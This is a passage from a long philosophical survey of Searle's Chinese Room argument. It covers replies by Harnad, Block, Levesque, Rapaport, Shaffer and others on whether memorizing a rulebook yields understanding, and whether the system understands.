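Computationalists also treat the Turing test as the best available evidence of a mind. Harnad means a demanding version in which the candidate must be able to correspond with anyone, for a lifetime, as a real pen-pal could. He grants for the sake of argument that a computer could pass this test in Chinese just by running a program.

Ordinarily nobody can check directly whether anyone else has a mind. We judge other people and animals by how they behave and how much they resemble us, and we can be wrong. To be certain, we would have to become the other creature, which is impossible. Harnad thinks computationalism creates one exception. Although the man can't become the computer, he can run its program. If the computer's understanding consists only in running that program, the man should then have the same understanding and can check whether he does. Harnad calls this "Searle's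 periscope", because it lets the man see past the barrier that normally hides other minds. The man finds that he doesn't understand Chinese, so Harnad concludes that the computer doesn't either.

A computationalist might reply that the computer is the right sort of thing to run the program and the man is not. Harnad answers that this gives up implementation-independence, and therefore computationalism itself. He also dismisses as ad hoc the suggestion that the same steps become mental if they happen fast enough.

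The periscope works only against the claim that understanding is nothing but computation. If a mind also needs sensors, or some other component that is not a program, the man cannot become the whole system by following rules, and his failure to understand does not show whether the system understands. Harnad therefore thinks Searle claimed too much, because the argument does not show that computation plays no part in understanding, or that researchers must study the brain to explain it.

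### Running the program and having the understanding

Harnad's argument and Cole's version of Searle's both assume that if understanding Chinese is just running a certain program, then whoever runs that program understands Chinese. Hayes denies that the man who has memorized the rulebook really runs the program. Block, Perlis and other critics accept that he does, but they reject this assumption. They hold that running the program produces understanding, though not necessarily in whoever runs it.

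Implementation-independence does not settle this disagreement. It implies that if the program produces understanding in one machine, it will do so in any other, but it leaves open who or what would have the understanding. Similarly, any qualified registrar who follows the procedure can marry a couple, but conducting the ceremony does not marry the registrar to anyone.

An obvious reply is that a wedding has a bride and groom as well as a registrar, whereas the memorized case has only the man. Harnad says that once Searle has memorized everything, he is the whole system. Critics must therefore suppose that memorizing and manipulating meaningless symbols creates a second conscious mind in him without his knowledge. Harnad finds this far-fetched and says that such ad hoc speculation could save even creationism.

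In his debate with Hayes and colleagues, Harnad asked whether the man would understand Chinese and, separately, whether anyone or anything else in him would. He answered no to both and described these answers as judgments of plausibility. The man's testimony directly supports only the first answer. For the second, Harnad has to rely on our general sense of what memorizing can do. That sense has some support, since people memorize long prayers and songs in languages they don't know, and nobody suspects that this creates a second mind in them. But the man differs from these people because he can use what he has memorized to answer any question a stranger might ask.

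The view that the man's head contains a second mind may be implausible, but the charge that it is ad hoc is weaker than it looks. A supposition is ad hoc if its only purpose is to protect a theory from a counterexample. Anyone who thinks that a computer running the program understands Chinese must already accept, given implementation-independence, that understanding occurs wherever the program runs, including in the man's head. Critics add only that the man is not the one who understands, and they have some independent reason to say so, because the Chinese answers about height and breakfast would not describe him.

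Harnad's views about other minds also create a difficulty for him. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, attributes to him the claim that there is "no evidence" of consciousness besides "private experience", and objects that it conflicts with Harnad's proposal for a stricter Turing test, which would also test a robot's ability to perceive and act. The claim would also limit the periscope. If private experience is the only evidence of consciousness, the man's experience is evidence about his own consciousness, and a second mind's experience would be private to that mind. The man could know that he did not understand Chinese without being able to tell whether another mind in his head did.

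### Why Searle ties understanding to consciousness

The man's report would be poor evidence even about himself if he could understand Chinese without being conscious of it. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to Searle, Harnad says that the relevance and credibility of the man's testimony depend completely on there being only one kind of meaning, the kind that conscious thoughts have. Thinking that the cat is on the mat feels like something, and Harnad considers this feeling essential to meaning anything. People can interpret a book or a computer's output as meaningful, but in his view only a conscious mind means anything by itself.

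Some critics concede that nobody in the memorized case consciously understands Chinese but say that there is unconscious understanding. Harnad thinks they have changed the meaning of "understanding". He accepts that we may "know" a telephone number we can't recall if our fingers can still dial it. But he thinks that exchanging letters for a lifetime without knowing what any of them said would be more like sleepwalking. He allows for unconscious mental states only in something that is otherwise conscious. The man meets that condition, so Harnad adds that such states must at least be able to become conscious. He thinks that any understanding of Chinese in the man could not.

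Searle had defended a similar requirement in 1990, the Connection Principle, which holds that an unconscious mental state must in principle be accessible to consciousness. His argument relies on aspectual shape, his term for the way someone thinks of a thing. A woman may want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet her new neighbour if she doesn't know they are the same person. Searle thought that every mental state presents its object in some such way, and that without actual or potential consciousness there is no fact about which way that is.

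Block objected that "in principle" makes the requirement too easy to meet. Searle allowed that people with a blockage could want water without ever being able to become conscious of that desire. As Block reads him, their desire counts as accessible because they are in the same brain state that makes other people conscious of wanting water. Block then imagined people more conscious than us, who notice themselves applying a rule that makes the "ng" in "singer" softer than the "ng" in "finger". By Searle's reasoning, we could have a blockage that keeps us from noticing the same rule. The Connection Principle would then allow the deeply unconscious rules that Searle wanted it to exclude.

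This reading of the principle might still help Searle in the case where the man has memorized the rulebook. There is no reason to think that the man's brain is in the same state when he recalls page numbers and shapes as a Chinese speaker's brain is when she thinks about hamburgers. But this argument relies on neurophysiology rather than on what the man can report. Defenders of strong AI also deny that understanding requires a particular kind of brain state.

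### Accessible to whose consciousness?

If the Connection Principle requires the understanding to be accessible to the man, then memorizing the rulebook produces no understanding of Chinese, because he cannot become conscious of any. But that reading assumes that any thought in the man's head must be his. A reader's thoughts are not accessible to the person in the next seat, but they are still mental because the reader can be conscious of them. If the Chinese system is a second subject, its thoughts would have to be accessible only to that system.

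On this more natural reading, the principle rules out an understanding of Chinese that could never be conscious for anyone, but it allows one that is conscious for a second mind. Searle could add that one brain can contain only one conscious subject, but he would need a separate argument for that, such as a principle against minds within minds.

The man's report cannot fill this gap, and Searle did not offer the principle to defend such reports. In his reply to the commentators, he said that he did not use introspection or give special authority to our knowledge of our own conscious states, which he thought was often rather imperfect. His claim was about what mental states are, and he said it had little or nothing to do with how we know about them.

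Block distinguishes two senses of "conscious". A state is conscious in the first sense if the person's reasoning and reporting processes have access to it, and in the second if there is something it is like to be in it. The man's report shows that Chinese thoughts are not available to the processes that produce his English answers. To show that these thoughts are not conscious in the second sense either, Searle would have to rule out that a state can be conscious in that sense when those processes cannot detect it. Block thinks this is an unsettled empirical question, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to reform cognitive science based on the answer.

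Searle rejected the first of these senses. He took consciousness to be awareness or sentience, which comes in degrees once it is present. Block had suggested that a driver on "automatic pilot" might make decisions that he could not report afterwards. Searle replied that such a driver is still conscious of the road, though only at the edge of his attention, and would crash if he were not. Searle could say the same about the unattended speech in the headphone experiment. The man who has memorized the rulebook is different, because he is not aware of any hamburgers even at the edge of his attention.

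Although Block objects to Searle's argument, he doubts that there is anything it is like to be the Chinese system, because consciousness may depend more on what carries out the symbol processing than on the processing itself. He also points out that Searle argued elsewhere that intentionality requires consciousness. If Block's doubt and Searle's doctrine are both correct, the Chinese system has no thoughts about hamburgers. Block was surprised that Searle did not apply this idea to the Chinese Room. The argument from consciousness is better than the one from the man's unawareness, because it would still work if the Chinese system were completely hidden from him.

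### A joke in Chinese and an understanding that leaves no mark

A joke can illustrate the felt part of understanding that Searle and Harnad think is missing. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, imagines someone telling Searle the same joke in Chinese and in English while he is in the original room. If Searle follows the rules correctly, he can respond appropriately to the Chinese version, but he won't get the joke or feel like laughing, whereas he finds the English version funny. Bishop concludes that in Chinese Searle only acts as if he understands, because he lacks the felt part.

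If the man memorized a program that also governed his voice, its instructions might include laughing at a joke. He would laugh in the right place without being amused. The example makes the difference between his English and his Chinese vivid, and it doesn't depend on asking him whether he understands, because real amusement usually comes unprompted. But defenders of the systems reply already agree that the man doesn't get the joke. They think the Chinese system might, and his lack of amusement is evidence against that only if he would have to feel any amusement the system had.

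In a 2002 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Penrose thought it implausible that there could be a "disembodied 'understanding'" that accompanies a person's work and "does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness". He was discussing his India-sized room, but the objection is stronger when the man has memorized the rulebook. The supposed understanding would then arise from his own deliberate thoughts, and it seems strange that he could think all of them and still have no idea what they were about.

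Defenders of the systems reply can object to the word "disembodied", because they think the understanding depends on the man's brain and stops when he stops working. The Chinese conversation also affects his consciousness in one way, by determining which shapes he has to think about next. Penrose is right that the man never becomes aware of what the conversation means. The critics claim that the man himself does not understand the story. His case therefore differs from the everyday ones that naturally lead us to expect such awareness, in which people who understand a story become conscious of what it is about.

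The encyclopedia also reports that Christian Kaernbach tested the idea of a separate virtual mind empirically in 2005, with negative results. Block's objection would apply to any test that relied on what the people doing the work noticed, because they would report the same thing whether or not there was another mind.

### What each side would have to show

Searle and Harnad can use the man's report to rule out a Chinese understander only if they show that any such understanding would belong to the man, or at least that he would notice it. He performs every step, which gives them some support, but Block's critics would need more, because someone can know each step without knowing what the steps amount to together. They could instead argue that understanding requires consciousness and that running a program is not enough to produce consciousness. The man's report would then no longer be their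 main evidence, and they would need a reason to think that consciousness depends on something besides the program.

To show that Searle has not refuted strong AI, Block and Perlis need only establish that the man could truthfully say the same thing whether or not a second mind understood Chinese. They need more to convince someone that this second mind exists, namely evidence that would be different if it did not. The Chinese answers can't provide that evidence by themselves, because Searle agrees that the program would produce them either way. And if he is right that understanding requires consciousness, they must also give a reason to think that the Chinese system has conscious experience, which Block himself doubts.

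## Whether memorizing the rules would give the man understanding

Most defenders of the systems reply accept that the man would still understand no Chinese after memorizing the rulebook. Searle's argument depends on this premise. If learning the rules taught the man Chinese, he would understand the hamburger story himself, and defenders of the reply would not need to posit a second mind in his head. A few critics think memorizing the rules would teach him Chinese, or at least that Searle has given no good reason to deny it.

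### Turing's chess program, learned by heart

Turing's paper chess machine, whose operator need not know that he is writing down chess moves, raises the same question about a simpler skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing had already written similar programs during the Second World War for the people then known as "computers", who helped decipher German messages. They didn't need to know what their programs were doing either. Suppose the chess operator memorizes a good set of instructions and works out every string in his head.

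He can now arguably play chess. He wins games without notes or help, and it doesn't matter that he never touches a piece, since people also play chess by post. But he doesn't know that he has an opponent or that a game is going on. If a friend sets up a board and asks him in English for a good move, he can't suggest one. He can find good moves only when the position reaches him in the right notation, and he doesn't know that they are chess moves. The encyclopedia leaves open whether he would know how to play "albeit with an odd phenomenology", meaning that it wouldn't feel to him like playing chess.

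Searle thought the man clearly lacks understanding, at least while he still has the book in front of him. ImperialViolet's blog post *Jon Searle I married a computer* (2002) reproduces a 1999 passage in which Searle moved his thought experiment to a chess room. The man wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess. Searle says they are completely wrong: "The man understands nothing of chess; he is just a computer."

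The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book Searle had reviewed, complained in The New York Review of Books that Searle's argument assumes what he has to prove. Searle replied that he in fact understands no Chinese and could not come to understand it by carrying out a program. He was not arguing that he fails to understand Chinese because he is just a computer. This reply answers the charge of circularity, but a critic of the memorized case would dispute that carrying out a program could not give him understanding.

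### Whether the man now speaks Chinese

Schmied (2004), in *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, argues that memorizing the program changes what the man can do, so Searle cannot assume he is as ignorant as before. In the original room, the man doesn't produce the Chinese answers by himself. If someone takes the program away, he stays the same, but the questions no longer get correct answers. He therefore doesn't speak Chinese, and Schmied thinks it uncontroversial that a person who doesn't speak a language can't understand stories in it. Once the man has memorized the program, the answers do come from him. According to Schmied, we can then no longer deny that he speaks Chinese, so Searle needs an independent reason to deny that he understands it.

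Searle has a reason to deny that the man understands Chinese, because the man can't tell us in English what he has just said in Chinese. He speaks Chinese only in the sense that he produces the right sentences, without using them to tell people things. If a waiter asks him in Chinese what he would like, and the rules lead him to order a hamburger, he will be surprised when it arrives.

The translation test has a limitation, because a woman who speaks only Chinese would fail it too. But she would fail because she knows no English. The man knows what hamburgers are and the English word for them, but he doesn't connect this knowledge with the Chinese symbols. He can't use his Chinese to get lunch when he is hungry, unless the rules happen to produce an order at the right moment.

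A more ambitious program would make the test harder to apply. As in Searle's robot variant, the man who has memorized the rules might receive coded descriptions of the table in front of him, along with instructions for moving his hand. If someone asked him in Chinese to point to the hamburger, he would point to it. He would fail only when the question was in English, and Searle would have to explain why that failure outweighs his success in Chinese. Searle's best answer is probably that the man still wouldn't know what he was pointing at or why.

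The philosopher Larry Hauser made a different objection in 2002, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. He accused Searle of concluding that he really understands nothing because it seems obvious to him that he understands nothing. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the man may be an exception. Hauser is right that how things seem to the man doesn't settle whether he understands. But the translation test depends on what the man can do with his supposed knowledge, and Hauser would have to explain why the man can do so little with it.

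### The Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), argues that whether the man learns Chinese depends on what is in the book he memorizes. Some books would teach him Chinese, such as a thorough manual for translating between Chinese and English, with instructions to translate each question into English, think of a reply and translate it into Chinese. Such a book would be no use to strong AI, because it relies on the man's understanding of English. But Searle needs a book that would let the man converse perfectly in Chinese without teaching him the language, and Levesque claims no such book exists.

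Since nobody knows what a real rulebook for Chinese would contain, Levesque tests his claim on addition. In his Summation Room, a man who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until he reaches an entry containing the sum, which he copies out. Levesque thinks it uncontroversial that this man is not adding, even if he has memorized the whole book, because he only looks up answers.

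But Book A would need 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 entries. A table with 10^20 entries, which he thinks is about the most anyone could build, would have only a one in 10^180 chance of covering a randomly chosen list.

Book B is little more than a pamphlet, and it gives the man four procedures:

1. Find the sum of two single digits in a table with ten rows and ten columns.
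2. Use the table three times to add a single digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 158, he looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, so the last digit is 5. He looks up the 1 from 15 with the 5 from 158 and finds 06, so the middle digit is 6. He looks up the 1 from 158 with the 0 from 06 and finds 01, so the first digit is 1, and the answer is 165.
3. Go through a column of twenty digits in this way, adding each one to the running total.
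4. Start with the rightmost column, write down the last digit of its total and carry the rest into the column to its left, until all ten columns are done.

Levesque claims that a man who memorizes Book B has learned to add, since most of us learned to add much the same way. The man may not realize this, because he may never have heard of addition and the book could use unfamiliar shapes instead of digits. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language. Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language without knowing that he does. Similarly, a man who memorizes a chess program may know how to play chess without knowing that the game is chess.

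Book B doesn't prove Levesque's general claim, because some other book might produce the sums by a trick. Levesque answers that once a table of all the answers is impossible, the man has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If the method works for any list and uses no outside help, Levesque would call it addition, however strange it looked. His example is a method for multiplying long numbers, published in 1962, which is very different from the one children learn and needs far fewer steps, but is still multiplication.

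Levesque then returns to Chinese. If nobody can fake the sums of twenty numbers, he asks, why would unrestricted conversation, which is far more complex, be easier to fake?

The argument is weakest on what counts as faking. Levesque shows that the rulebook can't be a list of ready-made answers, but Searle never said it was. He had in mind programs like Schank's, which work out their answers. Both sides can therefore agree that the man memorizes a method. Getting the right sums by a general method is adding, but Searle and his critics are arguing about whether getting the right Chinese answers that way is understanding Chinese.

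### Arithmetic questions in Chinese

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that a Chinese speaker can answer arithmetic questions such as "What is four times thirty-seven?", so a rulebook that lets the man pass for one must cover them too. There are infinitely many such questions, but a book has finitely many pages. Choi concludes that the arithmetic part of the book must contain an algorithm, a general procedure for working out answers, rather than a table of them.

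The argument does not need to appeal to infinity. No person can answer every arithmetic question, and a program that imitated a person could decline to multiply thousand-digit numbers. But a complete table could not be built even for short conversations. Block had imagined such a machine in 1981, with a stored reply for every possible conversation up to a fixed length. Choi calculates that a version for 100-word conversations, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10^400 entries, whereas the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

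Choi also defines knowing: a system knows a subject if it can give an unlimited number of independent answers about it while its own description stays the same length. A table fails because it needs a new entry for each new answer. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length fails too, because longer numbers require more circuitry. Book B as Levesque wrote it would also fail, since it stops at twenty numbers of ten digits. Levesque similarly concedes that we extend a "courtesy" to the man when we say he can add, because adapting the book to lists of any length would be so easy.

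Choi argues that the rulebook must know, because it contains the computation that generalizes, and distinguishes this view from the systems reply. If the man memorizes the book, that computation is in his head, but it doesn't follow from Choi's argument that the knowledge is his. Choi also sets consciousness aside and limits the argument to subjects in which we can specify what counts as a correct answer. Searle would say that a definition based on answers and the length of a description leaves out what he means by understanding.

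### What addition leaves open

A man can learn to add by manipulating symbols without learning which numbers the symbols stand for. If every numeral in Book B stood for twice its usual number, so that "5" meant ten, "7" meant fourteen and "12" meant twenty-four, all the sums would still be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who consciously thinks of numbers this way. She experiences a question about the sum of 5 and 7 as being about 10 and 14, but she still says "12", so her answers to questions about sums would never reveal the difference.

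Adding rules can eliminate some interpretations of the symbols. If the book also covered multiplication, the doubled meanings would no longer fit, because five times seven is thirty-five, but ten times fourteen is not seventy. A rulebook for Chinese would connect its symbols in many more ways, so it would eliminate far more interpretations. But a Chinese speaker also has to know that a certain word stands for hamburgers, which exist outside the rulebook. The man in the Summation Room doesn't need any such knowledge to add correctly.

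Many philosophers have thought that words get their meaning partly from contact with the things they refer to. In 1981 Putnam imagined a brain that had always been kept in a vat, isolated from the world. He argued that its word "vat" would not refer to vats, even if its sentences sounded like English. If he is right, rules about symbols are not enough to make a symbol mean "hamburger", whether the man memorizes the rules or reads them from a book. This supports Searle's conclusion for a different reason than Searle's own, and according to the encyclopedia, Searle resisted this view of meaning.

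An experiment that Christian Kaernbach published in 2005 bears on whether people pick up meanings as they learn rules. The encyclopedia mentions it as a test of the virtual mind reply. Participants learned to calculate in a finite field, a small closed system of numbers with its own addition and multiplication, but they saw letters in place of the numbers. They first worked from a table of the rules and later from memory. Those who didn't know what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of their meaning.

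Kaernbach also looked for knowledge that participants might have had but could not report, and found no trace of it. He compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of people who knew what the letters meant. The two patterns were quite similar, but he could explain this by the demands on memory and by the way some items make a particular response quicker.

This is some evidence for Searle's premise, and it doesn't rest only on self-reports. But Levesque could have predicted the result, since he denies that memorizing a table of answers teaches anyone to add, and the participants memorized a small table. The experiment is also weak evidence against a separate virtual mind, because hardly anyone who believes in one would expect such a small program to create it.

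### Relations among symbols

The computer scientist William Rapaport thinks that relations among symbols can be enough for understanding. According to *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007), syntax concerns relations among the members of one set, such as the words of a language, while semantics concerns relations between two sets, such as words and the things they stand for. But a mind contains representations of both words and things, so the relation between a word and a thing has a counterpart inside the mind, between two representations. Rapaport counts this relation as syntactic because both representations belong to one set.

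Rapaport takes an example from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who suggested that the mind represents numbers in three ways: as spoken words, as written numerals and as positions on a mental number line. The number line gives the words and numerals a meaning, although all three are patterns of activity in the same kind of neurons. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, thought the key to her learning language was discovering that everything has a name. In Rapaport's account, this discovery let her sort what was already in her mind into words, objects and the naming relations between them.

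Harnad objected in 1990 that such a system resembles a dictionary, in which every word leads only to other words. Rapaport replies that the brain is closed in the same way, because everything we learn about the world reaches us as neuron firings, and our understanding comes from the relations among them. Searle says that a robot's sensors would only give the man more symbols. Rapaport agrees but says that symbols are all any thinking creature gets, so they must be enough.

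Searle can object that neuron firings have causal powers that symbols lack. Rapaport's reply works only if what matters about the firings is their relations to one another, which is close to what strong AI claims. Jahren (1990) made this complaint about an earlier argument of Rapaport's in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, saying that it seems convincing only to someone who already accepts the foundations of strong AI.

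Searle and Rapaport may also mean different things by "syntax", as Jason Ford argued in 2010. For Searle, syntax is about shapes that the operator need not understand. But when Keller connected a word with her experience of water, she connected it with something that already had meaning for her. Rapaport replied that Ford had misunderstood him.

Even if Rapaport's theory is right, the man who memorizes the rulebook doesn't come to understand Chinese. He has the Chinese symbols and his idea of a hamburger in the same head, but the rules connect the symbols only with one another. If he learned which symbol went with which idea, as he would from Levesque's translation manual, the theory would explain how he came to understand the symbols. Rapaport accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because he regards him as a processor, which doesn't need to understand anything. He thinks the whole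 system understands Chinese.

### A hollow victory

Someone could still insist that the man understands Chinese in an unusual way. Poplog's *Responding to Searle*, part of an online text on AI and philosophy, considers a chess player who has no conscious knowledge of the rules but plays under post-hypnotic suggestion. People in this condition have been known to strongly deny having an ability and then display it. We might say that the player knows how to play chess in a non-standard way, and that the man likewise understands Chinese.

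The comparison is not very close. The hypnotized player has knowledge he isn't aware of, and he could presumably explain the rules if he became aware of it. The man who has memorized the rulebook is already aware of every rule he uses, and he would not learn which symbol means hamburger by becoming more aware of them.

Poplog objects that the proposal defeats itself even if we accept the comparison. Strong AI was supposed to show that a computer could understand Chinese in the straightforward way Chinese speakers do. If running the program gives the man only a strange kind of understanding, we can credit the computer with no more, which would be "a hollow victory".

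A supporter of strong AI might reply that the man's understanding is strange only because it is cut off from his English, his memories and his plans. A computer has no English or plans of its own, so its understanding of Chinese would not be cut off from them. This is reasonable, but it explains only why the man can't translate what he says. If the program has no connection with hamburgers except through words, a computer running it will have none either.

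Levesque might say that memorizing the rules would achieve more in the case of addition. A man who adds with unfamiliar symbols gets the same sums by much the same steps as anyone else, and once he learns which symbol stands for which digit, he can use the skill to check a restaurant bill. Learning that one symbol means hamburger would help the man with the Chinese rulebook much less, because he would have to learn the meanings of thousands of others before he could follow his own conversation.

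## Whether there is any reason to say that the system does understand

Anyone who claims that the system understands Chinese needs a reason beyond a gap in Searle's argument. The only reason Searle could find was that the man takes in the same questions and gives the same answers as a native speaker, and has a program that leads from one to the other. But the two sides disagree about whether input, output and a program are enough for understanding, so offering them as proof assumes the answer. This is what Searle meant when he said that the systems reply begs the question.

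### Whether Searle begs the question too

The charge is fair against someone who says only that the system must understand because it runs the right program. But it also applies to Searle. He writes that his example shows there could be two systems that pass the Turing test, "but only one of which understands". It shows this only if the Chinese system does not understand, which his opponents deny. He argues that a person could have the right input, output and program without understanding, "and hence" so could the systems that make up the person. Here he infers the parts' lack of understanding from the man's, which relies on the Part-Of principle again.

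Both sides agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but they disagree about whether the system does, so neither can assume its own view of the system when arguing against the other. Searle has to show that the system does not understand, and those who say it does have to show that it does. Copeland claims only that the system's lack of understanding does not follow from the man's, so he does not have to show either. For this reason he kept his "logical reply" separate from the systems reply. Damper thinks the distinction achieves little, because a systems reply that says only that the whole system could understand already includes Copeland's point.

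Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, accepts that nothing about the system follows from the man's ignorance. He still thinks that, because of Searle's example, Searle's opponents must explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. In his view, the example casts doubt on the belief that such a system understands, and that belief now needs positive support.

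### Shaffer's possible world

In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) says that both sides beg the question, because defenders of the systems reply merely assert that the room or the man understands Chinese, and Searle merely asserts that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Shaffer tries to avoid this problem by making a weaker claim.

Shaffer first sets out Searle's story as a list of statements, then adds the key premise that if the story is possible, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. He takes Searle to mean that there is no possible world in which the story is true and the handling of symbols produces understanding.

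To refute this, Shaffer describes a world that differs from ours at most in that its laws of nature allow meaning to emerge from sufficiently rich systems of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from molecules. He sees no contradiction in such a world and adds that it may be our own. Supporters of strong AI would then need to claim only that syntax might be sufficient for meaning, not that the man or the room understands Chinese. Searle would have to prove that syntax could not be sufficient.

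Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread the scope of the premise. "Syntax is not sufficient for meaning" means that syntax does not always produce meaning, not that it never does. The premise would be true if there were a single possible world with the syntax but without the meaning. In the same way, one rainy day without a flood shows that rain is not sufficient for flooding, even if some town floods whenever it rains.

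Shuyi Feng (冯书怡, 2020), in *模态版中文屋论证研究*, a study of this exchange written in Chinese, agrees with Nute about how to read the premise. But a premise that Shaffer has misread may still be false, and Feng finds a stronger argument in Shaffer's example. Let SY stand for "there is rich enough syntax" and SE for "there is meaning", and let □ mean "necessarily" and ◇ "possibly". The two sides then hold:

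- Strong AI: □(SY → SE), that syntax necessarily brings meaning with it.
- Searle: ◇(SY ∧ ¬SE), that there could be syntax without meaning.

Only one of these can be true. If Shaffer's world is one where syntax is sufficient in the full sense, then strong AI's claim is possibly true, or ◇□(SY → SE). In S5, a widely used system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so strong AI's claim would be true and Searle would be wrong.

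The first step is hard to justify. Shaffer says his world contains no contradiction, but he may only have failed to notice one. Feng compares strong AI's claim to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody has found a contradiction in the conjecture or in its denial, yet one of them must contain one. To justify saying that the conjecture is possibly true, a mathematician would need evidence that it is true. The same holds for strong AI's claim, and anyone who had evidence for it could use that evidence directly. Feng concludes that neither Shaffer nor Nute has settled whether the premise is true.

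Shaffer's example has another weakness as a defence of strong AI. If meaning emerges in his world only because of a special law of nature, then the program is not enough by itself even there, which is all Searle claimed. But computers in that world would still understand Chinese, and if our world has such a law, the system in the original room might understand it too, whatever is true in other possible worlds. So the example helps to keep open the claim that the system understands, but a reason to accept that claim has to come from evidence about our world.

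### Kurzweil's argument from performance

The most obvious evidence that the system understands Chinese is the quality of its answers. In his 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil accused Searle of contradicting himself by saying that the computer answers questions in Chinese convincingly but doesn't understand Chinese. Kurzweil thought that a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that didn't understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later claim that a system with the apparent ability to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". He thought this understanding lay in the pattern of the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make, just as his own understanding of English lay in patterns of connections among neurons.

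Searle contradicts himself only if convincing answers require understanding, and he denies that they do. But Kurzweil's point also works as an argument that the answers are evidence of understanding. Something has to explain how the system can give a sensible answer to any question, and in every familiar case the explanation is that the speaker understands.

Searle accepted much of this. In 1980 he wrote that if a robot behaved like a human being over a large range, it would be rational, and even irresistible, to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we found a man inside, matching symbols that meant nothing to him, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The rules would explain its behaviour, so we would no longer need to suppose that it had a mind. He told Kurzweil that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour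 is no evidence that it is conscious.

This assumes that the program and understanding can't both explain the system's answers. A complete account of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain would also explain her answers without mentioning understanding, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand. The program replaces understanding as the explanation only if running the program is not a way of understanding, which is what the two sides dispute.

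Searle had a better reason to treat the woman differently. He wrote that we credit dogs and monkeys with minds partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. Only the first reason applies to the system in the room. Its performance is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same performance by a stranger would be, though Searle goes too far in calling it no evidence.

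Dennett had made a similar argument in his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. A computer that runs an oil refinery really controls it rather than simulating control, and Dennett called such abilities "control powers". According to him, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could duplicate all the control powers of a human brain. Such a program could govern everything a body did, including what it said about its own experiences. Dennett asked where the physical effects of the brain's remaining powers would show up, if not in behaviour. He thought that anything with all the brain's control powers would give its owner a mind, just as anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food.

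Searle replied that two systems can have the same effects while working on different principles. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance. He is right that the same behaviour can have different causes. But both locomotives pull the train, and Dennett could say that understanding is more like pulling a train than like burning coal. The comparison does not show which differences inside a system matter to whether it understands.

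### Stomachs, hearts and livers

Searle also argued that if we attribute understanding to the Chinese system because it has input, output and a program in between, we must attribute it to our digestive organs too. A stomach takes in food and passes on food products, and Searle held that at some level of description it also processes information and runs any number of programs. He saw no principled way to include the Chinese system while excluding the stomach, heart or liver.

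Searle thought some people in artificial intelligence had come close to accepting this result. McCarthy had written in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle objected that if this were literally true, minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could not explain what makes a mind different from a liver.

A defender of the systems reply does not have to agree with McCarthy that thermostats have beliefs. Unlike the room, a stomach does not answer questions about restaurants, and understanding Chinese may require a demanding kind of organization that very few things have.

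Searle's supporters might say that an ingenious observer could find even this organization in a stomach. She could record everything a stomach does in the hour after lunch, then label the first contraction as the question of whether the customer ate his hamburger, the last as the answer "no", and the ones in between as steps of the Chinese program. Under these labels, the stomach has run the program for one short conversation.

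But a program also determines what would have happened if the input had been different. If the question on the slip had been whether the customer left a tip, the man in the room would have turned to other pages and produced an answer to that. We can't learn from the labels what the stomach would have done. To run the program, a system has to be organized so that the right steps would follow for an enormous number of questions, including those nobody ever asks. The observer could keep adding labels for new questions, but she would have to work out the Chinese answers first, so she, not the stomach, would be answering the questions.

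Both the original room and the memorized case meet this condition, because the man would have followed different rules if he had received different symbols. The defender therefore has a principled way to distinguish the Chinese system from a stomach, but he has not yet given a reason to think that a system organized this way understands anything.

### Whether information is in the eye of the interpreter

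Searle expected his critics to say that the Chinese system processes information while the stomach processes only food. He answered that the information in the Chinese symbols exists only for programmers and interpreters, who could treat the contents of his stomach as information too.

This claim does not depend on the man's point of view, and Searle later took it further. Müller reports that Searle came to hold that whether something is a computer depends on how an observer describes it, and that everything is a digital computer under some description. Müller doubts this, pointing out that the theory that the brain is a computer would be empty if trains, trees and bumblebees were computers too.

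Shaffer answers in a footnote that what matters about syntax is structure, and that structures are as real as anything else. A different question would have led the man to a different page. This is a fact about the system's structure, and it would be true even if nobody were watching.

Damper gives a more practical example, a computer that manages a car engine. It senses the engine's condition and adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver or designer having to interpret its output. It can do this because it has sensors and controls, so the example is better support for understanding in a robot than in the original room, where the output is a slip of paper that has no effect until somebody reads it.

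Even if a system's structure doesn't depend on an observer, the meaning of its symbols might. Müller describes a set of electrical switches that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One person can describe the switches as performing the logical operation "exclusive or", and another can describe them as finding the last digit of the sum of two binary digits. Both descriptions fit the structure equally well. If the Chinese program is like this, its structure is real, but the structure alone does not make the symbols about hamburgers. Requiring a particular organization answers the stomach objection but doesn't solve this problem.

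### Attaching meaning to the symbols

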